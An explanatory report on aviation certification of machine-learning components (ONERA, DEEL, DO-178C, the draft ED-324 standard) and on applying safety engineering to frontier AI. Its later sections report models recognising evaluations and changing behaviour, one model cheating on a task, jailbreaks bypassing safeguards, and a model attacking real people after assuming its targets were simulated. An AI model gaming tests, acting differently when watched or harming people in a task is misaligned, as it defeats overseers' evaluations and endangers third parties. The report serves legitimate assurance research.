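# ONERA's machine-learning certification work and the assurance of frontier AI

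## How aircraft software is certified and why machine learning does not fit

An aviation authority certifies an aircraft or a piece of equipment when it accepts evidence that the product meets the safety rules. The two leading authorities for airliners are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Their methods for certifying software were developed for programs that people write instruction by instruction. In machine learning, a training procedure instead adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Aerospace engineers are still working out how an authority could accept such a model on an aircraft. Researchers who study frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, have begun to ask whether aviation's methods would work for these models too.

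Much of the aviation work happens in Toulouse. ONERA, the French aerospace research laboratory, contributes researchers to DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a French and Canadian research programme. The technology institute IRT Saint Exupéry and the AI institute ANITI, both in Toulouse, run DEEL with IVADO and CRIAQ in Montreal. IRT Saint Exupéry (2021) reported that the programme had a budget of 30 million euros over five years, 27 partners and 75 people.

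Claire Pagetti and Kevin Delmas of ONERA contributed to the DEEL white paper by Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. Pagetti also holds the CertifAI research chair. According to ANITI, the chair's members take part in DEEL's certification work and in the international group drafting a standard for machine learning in aircraft. The chair's slides, ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023), define certification as the evaluation of an argument that a system complies with the regulations. The accepted way to comply, according to the slides, is to rely on mature standards, which do not yet exist for machine learning.

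### From the aircraft down to the software

Authorities certify software only as part of a larger product. The computer scientist John Rushby explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) that the FAA certifies only complete aircraft or engines, because many hazards come from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems. Certification therefore starts with the aircraft's functions, such as flight control or fuel management. Engineers ask what would happen if each function failed. They count wrong or unintended behaviour as failure, as well as loss of the function, because a function that misbehaves is often more dangerous than one that stops.

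The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) divides failures into five classes. A catastrophic failure would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A hazardous failure would greatly reduce safety margins, leave the crew too overloaded to be relied on, or seriously injure or kill a few people. A major failure would significantly reduce safety margins or significantly increase the crew's workload, and a minor failure would do either slightly. Failures in the fifth class have no effect on safety, though they may inconvenience passengers.

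The more severe the class of failure, the rarer it must be. For a catastrophic failure the limit is about one in a billion per flight hour, and Rushby shows how such a figure can be derived. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about 10⁷ hours in total, and each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failures per system. If none of those 100 failures is to happen in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of at most roughly 10⁻⁹ per hour. The number is an aid to judgement, and meeting it is not enough, because no single failure may have catastrophic consequences, however improbable it is.

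The severity class, together with any protection from the system's architecture, determines the software's design assurance level, a grade from A to E that sets how much evidence the developers must produce. DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), the standard for developing and verifying airborne software, sets the objectives this evidence must address but leaves the choice of method largely to the developer. The rates in the table are order-of-magnitude figures from the FAA. The counts of objectives come from Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* and Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, which differ by one at Level C.

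| Level | Worst failure the software could cause | Target rate per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 or 63 |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | None | 0 |

There is a puzzle in this table. The rates concern how often something fails, while the objectives concern whether the software is correct, and a higher level simply asks for more of them. Why should more evidence of correctness mean fewer failures per hour? Rushby's answer, which builds on earlier work by other researchers, goes through the idea of perfect software, meaning software that would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. Nobody can be sure a program is perfect, but one can hold a degree of belief that it is, and then:

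P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, so the first term is 1, and they require enough random testing to push the second below about one in a thousand. Aviation assumes that imperfect software will fail, so the second term is 1 and the development process alone must make the first small enough. Rushby doubted that it does. From recorded incidents, he guessed that the real failure rate of recent software was closer to 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. If testing of the whole aircraft accounts for a factor of 10⁻³, the Level A process may contribute only about 10⁻⁴. He was writing about DO-178B, the 1992 edition, but DO-178C updates that edition without rewriting it, so his doubt still applies.

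### One requirement, followed to the code

In an invented example, the system requirement is that the crew must get a warning whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Software must meet part of that requirement. The software team writes a high-level requirement that the program shall switch on the warning within half a second of the height reading dropping below 500 feet while the gear sensor reads "up". Designers break this into low-level requirements precise enough to code from: read the height ten times a second, compare it with 500, check the gear sensor, set the output. A programmer writes the height and gear checks as a single *if* with two conditions. Testers, working from the requirements, then try 490 feet with the gear up (warning), 490 feet with the gear down (no warning) and 510 feet with the gear up (no warning).

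Traceability means recorded links along this whole path, in both directions. A reviewer can follow them down from a requirement to check that nobody forgot it, or up from any line of code to find out why it is there. If a branch in the code mutes the warning above a certain speed and cannot be traced to a requirement, either a requirement is missing or the branch must be removed.

Designers sometimes add a requirement that does not trace to any higher-level requirement. Suppose the height sensor flickers, and the designers decide to wait for two low readings in a row before sounding the alarm. Nobody at the aircraft level asked for this wait, and it delays a safety warning by a tenth of a second. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and Holloway notes that it must go back to the system safety engineers for analysis.

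The level determines how much of the chain a team must document. In Holloway's breakdown of Level D, the team traces the high-level requirements to the system requirements and tests the finished program against the high-level requirements, but need not verify the low-level steps in between. Level A adds a demanding test criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The three tests above meet this criterion for the gear warning. Rushby finds three purposes for the criterion: to make the testing thorough, to force the team to write requirements as detailed as the branches of the code, and to expose code that no requirement reaches.

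According to Rushby, essentially all the known failures of flight software came from faulty requirements, and none from programming errors.

### Where a neural network breaks the chain

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural network that finds a runway in a camera image to show what goes wrong. The first problem is the requirement. Unlike the requirement for the height comparison, it can't be written out in full, because nobody can describe every way a runway may look across all weather, light and sensor quirks. Engineers instead supply millions of images and assume that the examples will complete the requirement. They must then describe the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work, and show that the images represent it properly.

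A reviewer cannot trace the individual parts of a neural network to requirements. A network consists largely of weights, the numbers by which it multiplies signals passing between units. Connecting two layers of 50 units each takes 2,500 weights. Training sets them all together to reduce the total error on the images, so no engineer chose any one weight to meet a particular requirement. Vidot and colleagues conclude that trace links cannot show that such an implementation is complete.

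Coverage also means much less for a neural network. The code that runs a network is mostly loops of multiplication and addition, and much the same code could be used to find runways or birds. A few images will exercise nearly every line of it, whether or not the network can recognise a runway in fog. Developers can still trace that code to a written description of the layers, but they cannot do the same for the learned numbers that determine the network's behaviour. Delseny and colleagues argue more generally that data essentially determine what a learned component does, whereas instructions determine what a classical one does.

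Unintended behaviour is harder to find in a neural network than in ordinary code, where an unintended branch stands out because no requirement justifies it. An error that a network has learned from mislabelled or unbalanced images is not located in any one part of it, and the usual reviews and tests are not guaranteed to find it.

Vidot and colleagues expect the existing regulation to remain valid for models whose training ends before they are installed on an aircraft. Roughly, it requires a system to safely perform its intended function in all foreseeable conditions. That requirement can apply to a neural network, but an applicant cannot use the accepted route to show that a network meets it. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* accepts DO-178C as a means of compliance, but the applicant should then satisfy every objective for the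 assigned level, and a network cannot satisfy the objectives about tracing. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw reported in *ML meets aerospace* (November 2024) that commercial aircraft still carried no AI components.

Applicants may propose an alternative method. The older DO-178B already allowed this if the method met the "intent" of an objective but, as Rushby points out, the standard seldom states that intent. An applicant who wants to replace the coverage objective has to guess which of its three purposes count. The emerging guidance for trained models, called learning assurance, has to supply new objectives, and someone has to explain why those objectives are enough.

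### Standards and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, for why a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A common definition, from the British Ministry of Defence, adds that the case must be compelling, comprehensible and valid. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) sensibly drops those adjectives, since a bad safety case is still a safety case. For the gear warning, the main claim might be that the crew hears the alarm in time whenever they need it. Test results and sensor records would be evidence. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim, and the writers also have to state their assumptions, such as that the height sensor works over snow.

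An applicant that follows a standard shows that it met the standard's requirements, while an applicant that writes a safety case has to explain why the result is safe but has more freedom in choosing how to show it. Rushby nevertheless calls the two approaches "fundamentally similar". The committee that writes a standard debates what evidence would show a whole class of products to be safe, and so builds a generic safety case. It then publishes the list of evidence but generally does not record the argument.

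Holloway and Graydon, working at NASA for the FAA, tried to write down the argument missing from DO-178C. For Level D, the argument rests on two premises, that the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements and that the finished program satisfies them. It also assumes that the system requirements were valid and sufficient. DO-178C therefore treats safety as correctness against requirements, which a runway detector trained on images cannot fully provide.

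Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction partly supports Rushby, since they did find an argument. In many places, though, they found no stated reason why meeting a group of objectives should be enough, and could only assert that it is. In an earlier, preliminary sorting of the 71 objectives at Level A, Holloway judged that 21 bear directly on whether the software is correct, 36 on how much confidence one can have in its correctness, and 14 on context.

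Rushby sees real merits in standards. They draw on the experience of a whole industry and set a solid minimum, so systems built to them are very likely to be adequately safe. But standards are slow to change and can hold back new designs and methods. A standard may also demand too much of a particular system in one area and too little in another, and because its safety argument is unstated, nobody may notice.

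A safety case can be tailored to its system, which may give stronger assurance for less money, and it leaves more room for new techniques. Rushby worries about whether anyone can trust it, especially when parts of it are novel. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found the aircraft's safety case worthless. A single case also doesn't get the scrutiny of a standard, which many specialists debate for years and then work with.

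Aviation's success with standards may be partly due to conditions in the industry rather than the text of the standards. Rushby points out that passenger aircraft closely resemble one another, that new generations come 10 or 20 years apart, and that a few experienced companies build them under close oversight. He thought a single standard might suit medical devices less well because they vary so much.

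The models that ONERA and DEEL study are close to these favourable conditions. Delseny and colleagues consider only models that are trained on labelled examples before the system enters service and do not change afterwards. Each network in ANITI's examples has one function, such as advising a pilot how to avoid another aircraft or finding a runway. Engineers also know the aircraft that the model will be part of, so they can work out how a wrong output would affect it and set a level accordingly.

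A general-purpose model has no such surroundings. The same model may answer medical questions, write software and operate other programs for people whose purposes its developer does not know in advance, so nobody can begin by listing its functions as they would for an aircraft. Its training also draws on learning without labels and on trial and error, which Delseny and colleagues exclude. Others have extended the comparison to frontier AI, mostly starting from aviation in general.

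## How ONERA and DEEL build the case for a trained model

The 2021 DEEL white paper lists the evidence that engineers lack when they want to put a trained model into a certified system. Delseny wrote it with Pagetti and Delmas of ONERA and specialists from Airbus, Safran, Thales, Renault, the railway company SNCF and the French defence procurement agency, among others. Guillaume Soudain of EASA was one of its reviewers. The group considered only offline training on labelled examples, which they thought "a reasonable first step towards certification", but covered systems of every criticality. They left out cybersecurity and did not go into how a finished model gets onto an aircraft's computer.

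A model can be wrong even if nobody makes a mistake in training it. The type of model may be unable to represent the true relationship closely. The training examples are only a sample of the inputs the model will receive, and the training algorithm may not find the best solution for those examples. Some error will always remain, so an applicant has to show that it is acceptable.

Delseny and colleagues name seven main challenges. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the missing evidence would be roughly this:

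| Challenge | What nobody can yet show well enough |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic assessment | How often the network will be wrong in service, as a figure that engineers can set against a target failure rate |
| Resilience | That the whole system stays safe when the network does give a wrong answer |
| Specifiability | That the written requirements say completely and correctly what the network should do |
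| Data quality and representativeness | That the labels are right and the images cover the conditions in which the aircraft will fly |
| Explainability | Why the network gave a particular answer, in terms that an engineer, a pilot or an accident investigator can use |
| Robustness | That a smudge on the lens or an unusual shadow will not change the answer |
| Verifiability | That the network meets its requirements on images that nobody has tried |

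They look beyond the model to the system around it for only one of the seven, resilience. One way to provide resilience is to add a guard, a simpler component that checks or limits what the model does.

The white paper influenced a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Some of the white paper's contributors also sat on the committee drafting the standard, a joint committee of EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and SAE International, its American counterpart. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer list the white paper among the draft's influences, along with a method for assuring autonomous systems from the University of York and an American standard for self-driving vehicles.

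### The W-shaped process

Learning assurance is the planned work of finding and correcting errors in how a model learns. It should give enough confidence that the model meets its requirements, copes with disturbed inputs and performs well on data it has not seen. EASA introduced this use of the term, and the draft standard has adopted it.

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left side goes down from requirements to design and code, and the right side comes back up through tests of each level. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint project with a company that develops vision systems for aircraft, credits the project's 2020 report with adapting the V to machine learning by adding another one, which makes a W. The first V produces a trained model and the second puts it on the aircraft. In outline, a team works through these steps:

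1. Systems engineers give the model its share of the system's requirements, such as the distance from which it must find a runway. The team also describes the operational design domain, for example the range of weather, light and approach angles.
2. The team writes requirements for the data, covering completeness, accuracy and correct labels. It then collects and checks the data and divides them into sets for training, for choosing between versions during development, and for the final test.
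3. Developers choose a type of model and train it. They record the data, tools and settings, so that an auditor can find out how any given version came about.
4. Verifiers test the trained model on data kept apart from training. EASA also asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the model may do on new data than on the data it has seen.
5. The team freezes the model and writes an unambiguous description of it for the people who will implement it.
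6. Software engineers turn this description into code for the aircraft's computer under DO-178C. A separate standard applies to parts built as hardware.
7. Verifiers check that the onboard version still behaves like the trained model, then test the whole system against its original requirements.

Suppose an auditor asks why the runway detector can be trusted in light fog. No line of code deals with fog, but the auditor can check that the operational design domain includes light fog, that the data requirements called for foggy images, and that the test set contained enough of them. Training records show which images were used to train the installed version, and the model description links that version to the code. But no record shows that training on the foggy images produced weights that handle fog correctly, so this part of the case depends on tests.

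*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a 2026 blog post about EASA's latest guidance, reports that the agency describes the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about a model. Defining the domain for each neural network and keeping the definitions linked remains a key difficulty.

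According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is instead concerned that the draft standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the resulting product. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the model and then show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include the expected error, the statistical confidence in the model's output and the effect of small changes in the input. Rushby had a similar doubt about conventional software, where a good process was supposed to make failures rare but nobody could show how rare.

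### Copying the model onto the aircraft

ONERA researchers have worked in detail on the step between the two halves of the W. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre, Pagetti and colleagues from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA ask how an applicant can show that the model on the aircraft is the same as the one that passed its tests.

The model on the aircraft will rarely produce exactly the same outputs as it did in training. Developers train a model with software such as Keras or PyTorch, while the aircraft runs different code, often on a different processor. A neural network does a great many additions, and because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, the order of those additions can change the result. A machine that kept only three digits would add 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right and get 100, because it would round away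 each 0.4 in turn. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101.

Valot and colleagues propose a requirement they call semantics preservation. The onboard version must implement the model description, and it must meet the model's performance limits on the data wherever the trained model does. This approach falls between two others. An applicant could repeat every test on the aircraft's computer and correct the implementation if a test failed, or it could work out exactly how the training software calculates and reproduce that bit for bit. The second option takes a great deal of work and is valid for only one version of the software.

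To show this, they divide up the permitted error. Let *f* be the true answer, *f₁* the trained model's answer and *f₂* the onboard version's answer. *M* is a measure of error, such as the worst error on the test data, and *R* is the most that the designers allow. The engineers look for a reserve *g* and a permitted difference *ε* such that:

if |M(f, f₁)| ≤ R − g and max |f₁ − f₂| ≤ ε, then |M(f, f₂)| ≤ R

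The trained model must therefore beat its limit by the reserve *g*, which leaves room for the copy to be slightly different.

In an invented example, a model estimates a helicopter's weight, the permitted worst error is 10 kilograms, and the trained model's worst error on the test data is 8. The onboard version may then differ from the trained model by at most 2 kilograms on any test input, because its error can't exceed the trained model's error plus the difference between the two versions. With a difference of 3 kilograms, the onboard version might still be within the limit, since the difference could cancel part of the error, but the rule would no longer guarantee it. If the trained model's worst error were already 10, the onboard version would have to match the trained model exactly.

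Valot and colleagues derive separate formulas for other common measures. For the accuracy of a classifier, they use a table instead. The engineers calculate how far accuracy could fall for different sizes of *ε*, then choose the largest *ε* for which the fall is acceptable.

The two versions also differ less when the model description specifies more, though adding detail takes more work. A purely mathematical description leaves the most open. More detailed descriptions fix the number format, then the order of every operation, and finally how the processor carries out each one. At that last level, the two versions should match exactly.

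They tried the method on two models for helicopters. One estimates the aircraft's weight from 20 measurements, each taken at 16 points in time, and the other is a small network that calculates loads on the aircraft. Both were trained in Keras. The engineers exported them to ONNX, a widely used file format for neural networks, and generated C code. The available open-source code generators did not support the weight estimator's main layer type, so the engineers rebuilt that model by hand in Scade, a commercial tool with its own code generator.

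The team ran the code on an NXP T1042, an embedded processor, and ran versions with different number formats on an Intel server. They compared each version's outputs with the trained model's, on 4,288 samples for the weight estimator and 2,000 for the load model. The table gives the largest difference they measured. The paper gives no physical units.

| Onboard version | Weight estimator (limit 0.008) | Load model (limit 0.015) |
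|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, T1042 | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 32-bit floating point, server | 0.0000007 | 0.0000003 |
| 16-bit floating point, server | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 16-bit integers, server | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integers, server | 0.002 | 0.01 (fails) |
| Shortened 32-bit format (BF16), server | 0.02 (fails) | 0.01 (fails) |
| 12-bit integers, server | 0.02 (fails) | 0.03 (fails) |
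| 10-bit integers, server | 0.03 (fails) | 0.1 (fails) |

On the embedded processor, the largest difference was more than 10,000 times smaller than the limit. The coarser formats came much closer to the limit, and the coarsest failed. Valot and colleagues mark two entries for the load model as failures, which is puzzling because the difference of 0.01 is below the limit of 0.015.

Each limit in the table comes from the measure that allows the smallest difference. The weight estimator's worst error was 0.55 and the designers allowed 1.0, so on that measure alone the copy could have differed by about 0.44. But the designers also required the model to account for at least 83% of the variation in the true values, and it accounted for 84.1%. That small margin reduced the permitted difference to 0.008.

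The method separates the work of data scientists from that of software engineers. Data scientists test the trained model against the true answers. Software engineers then need only the model description, the permitted difference and a set of the trained model's outputs. Because they don't need the true answers, they could in principle compare the two versions on many unlabelled inputs.

However, the experiments used only the test data, so they show faithful copying only on those samples. Valot and colleagues say that the test set may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for this purpose, and suggest that later work might prove the limit on the difference or bound the probability of exceeding it. ONNX also sometimes leaves out details of how an operation should work, and a working group has begun to write a stricter profile for safety-related uses. It is unclear whether a converted model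 is equivalent to the original unless the export tools have been qualified or reviewed, or have a sufficient record in service.

A faithful copy of the trained model can also be unsafe. If the training data contained no flights with a load hanging under the helicopter, the trained model might estimate the weight badly on such a flight, and a perfect copy would be just as wrong. The model's designers also supplied the performance limits. Only a safety analysis of the whole system can determine whether an error of 1.0 is tolerable, because that depends on how the rest of the helicopter uses the estimate.

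### A safety case inside the standard

An applicant will have to meet many objectives besides faithful copying, and explain why its evidence is enough for each. In 2022, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* applied safety-case methods to this task, using ACAS Xu as the example. ACAS Xu tells an uncrewed aircraft how to avoid a collision. It relies on very large tables of advice, which researchers have trained neural networks to replace.

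The study uses assurance-case patterns, which are argument templates that engineers can fill in for a particular system. A pattern might start with the claim that the training data are adequate, then require evidence that the labels are correct, that the data cover the operational design domain and that no test data leaked into training. The study's patterns organise evidence from the development of the ACAS Xu model around the objectives of the draft standard. Some of the study's authors were active members of the committee writing the standard, but they presented the work as their own free interpretation of a text that could still change.

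A standard and a safety case can therefore work together, but the main claim here is that the applicant has complied with the standard. Whether compliance would make the system safe enough is a separate question, which Holloway and Graydon often found unanswered in DO-178C.

### How far the rules have got

The standard is late. The slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. In late October, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, listed it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026.

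The first edition will be narrower than the white paper. It covers only models trained offline on labelled data, and only up to design assurance level C. The worst permitted consequence of a failure is therefore "major", and an applicant cannot use the standard if the safety analysis finds that a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not yet agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and that EASA will not accept machine learning at those levels for now.

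SAE International and EUROCAE also exclude continual learning, in which a model keeps changing after it enters service, and present this as a way to limit risk. A second edition should cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EUROCAE plans a report for mid-2027 on what that would require.

Some applicants have begun seeking approval without waiting for the standard. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A wrong recommendation would do little harm, so the function is at level D. Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, the data and the training. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing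 rules. EASA handles early applications similarly, using special conditions based on its own guidance.

EASA has published that guidance as a series of non-binding concept papers. They sort AI systems by the role left to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention during operation. The second issue, from March 2024, covered machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue that adds Level 3, which it calls advanced automation. The proposal also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. Comments closed on 12 August.

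Binding rules are further behind. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, it covers Levels 1 and 2. The comment period ended in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

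This work has only begun to cover generative AI. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that the proposed third issue covers large language models and allows some use of off-the-shelf ones, provided that the criticality of their function is strictly limited and their performance is carefully evaluated. The post adds that EASA still does not think it can certify general-purpose AI, in the hypothetical sense of a system that could do any task. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) listed large language models among the "emerging technologies" still to be discussed.

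## Aircraft safety engineering applied to frontier AI

Aviation authorities have barely begun to consider general-purpose models, but two safety engineers, Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, have compared their own field with the practice of frontier AI companies. Their comparison is not part of ONERA's or DEEL's work. Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They presented the comparison in November 2024 at a UK AI Safety Institute conference on safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out which dangers they will look for and how they will respond. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe themselves as outsiders to AI research. They assessed the frameworks of 2024, and AI companies have since begun to write safety cases.

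### Eight steps from the environment to the safety case

Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the engineering of a critical system to eight steps. The table applies them to an autopilot that holds an aircraft's altitude. Some details of the example are invented.

| Step | For the autopilot |
|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Engineers describe the aircraft, its aerodynamics, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors and how often they fail |
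| 2. System requirements | The autopilot must keep the aircraft within 100 feet of the chosen altitude |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Engineers look for ways this function could cause harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command |
| 4. Safety requirements | A catastrophic pitch-down must be too rare to expect in the life of all aircraft of the type, and no single fault may cause one |
| 5. Requirements validation | Engineers check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard |
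| 6. System specification | Designers set out how the autopilot will work, including which sensors it reads and how far it may move the controls |
| 7. Implementation and verification | Engineers build the autopilot and show that it meets the specification and the safety requirements |
| 8. Safety case | The developer argues from all this work that the autopilot is safe enough to fly |

Engineers usually repeat these steps until the analysis stops changing. For example, a fire-suppression system reduces the danger of a fire among the electronics, but it can also fail, so the engineers have to analyse that hazard too.

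Steps 6 and 7 are difficult even for a network that only finds runways, because trained models are opaque. For a general-purpose model, the first five steps are difficult too, because its environment and function are not known, which leaves little for a hazard analysis to examine. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building applications on the model must carry out those steps, and that its developer should ask which general claims about the model would help them most.

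Bloomfield and Rushby see the same reasoning behind the FAA's practice of certifying aircraft, engines and propellers but never software alone, since hazards are in the environment. Software, like the metal in a component, must also be of good general quality, but that alone doesn't make an aircraft safe. They found that much of the discussion of AI assurance was about this general quality.

Bloomfield and Rushby found that none of the company or national frameworks they examined mentioned guards or any other way for the rest of a system to compensate for an unreliable model. The frameworks relied on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and on adjusting the model itself, an approach that Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding the henhouse.

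### What aircraft accidents imply for AI tests

Rushby had earlier traced the known failures of flight software to faulty requirements. He and Bloomfield now claim more broadly that every modern aircraft accident has resulted from requirements that engineers had not properly validated, and none from failed verification. They cite no survey of accidents. Presumably they mean accidents caused by the design of an aircraft's systems, since pilots' mistakes and poor maintenance also cause crashes.

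Bloomfield and Rushby use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the developers had not dealt with the likelihood or the hazards of a fault in a single sensor. Software that pushes the nose down in response to a false reading may be doing exactly what its specification requires, in which case it will pass any test based on that specification.

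Tests of AI models can miss hazards in the same way. If a company lists the kinds of misuse it fears and checks that its model refuses to help with them, a perfect score would not show that the list was complete. Bloomfield and Rushby thought that the companies' commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit focused too narrowly on malicious users and hypothetical future systems. They also wanted companies to consider ordinary errors, unemployment and a flood of mediocre information that erodes trust in institutions. They argued that even a minor harm may become intolerable when AI repeats it on a vast scale.

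The aviation record doesn't mean that verification matters less for AI. Verification works for aircraft because engineers understand the code and spend a lot of time and money checking it. They cannot check a large trained model the same way, so an AI company could get the requirements wrong and also fail to meet them.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

A safety case should state how often the system will fail dangerously and how confident its writers are in that figure. Bloomfield and Rushby give as examples a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour and 95% confidence, which means expecting to be wrong one time in twenty. One can calculate how much testing would support such a claim.

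If failures occur at a constant rate *λ* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). Testers who have seen no failures can be 95% confident that the true rate is below *λ* once this probability has dropped to 5%:

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of one in a billion hours, *T* is about 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years. Rushby's imaginary fleet of 100 aircraft flies about 10 million hours in its lifetime, so the test would need the lifetime flying hours of 300 such fleets. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

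For a chatbot, counting queries makes more sense than counting hours. If one query in a million gets a dangerous answer and the service handles a billion queries a day, it will give 1,000 dangerous answers a day. By the same formula, testers could support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million by running 3 million queries without a failure. A computer can easily run that many, but someone has to judge the answers, which would take one person about 25 working years at a minute each. To expect no more than one dangerous answer a day, the company would need a rate of one in a billion, and supporting that claim would take a thousand times as many queries.

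The formula assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use. Three million rewordings of 300 questions would not be three million independent trials. A new version of the model may also behave differently, so earlier trials may not apply to it. DEEL avoids this problem by considering only models that do not change after training.

Adversarial users break the assumption that trials represent actual use, because they search for inputs that make the model fail. Someone who finds a phrase that gets around the safeguards can use it repeatedly and share it, however rare it was in the test. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, reported that every system the institute had tested remained open to some kind of bypass. It also reported that safeguards had improved between generations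 of models, with the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rising from minutes to several hours.

### Models that recognise a test

Another weakness of test evidence for frontier models is that a model can pick up the signs of a test without anyone having programmed it to do so, and could then behave differently than it would in use. Conventional avionics software doesn't have this problem. An altitude-hold program that receives the same sensor readings on a test bench and in flight will do the same thing in both. Programmers can write software that detects a test, as Volkswagen's did for diesel emissions, but a reviewer who traces each branch of the code to a requirement has a chance of finding that code.

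The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which held the 2024 conference under its former name, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being evaluated to nearly the American level in a few months.

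A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would elsewhere. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

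*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment in which another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, faced a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

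Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the test's purpose substantially improved or worsened the results, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. That may help explain peralice's result, since the added sentence also revealed what the benchmark measured. An evaluator therefore can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

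A model may also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. However, it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people.

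### Doubts and representative applications

Bloomfield and Rushby want safety cases to record doubts like these. In their method, Assurance 2.0, anyone can attach a "defeater", a claim that expresses a doubt, to any part of the argument. Before the case is finished, its writers must refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. They can keep refuted defeaters on file so a later reviewer with the same worry can see the answer. The two regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance.

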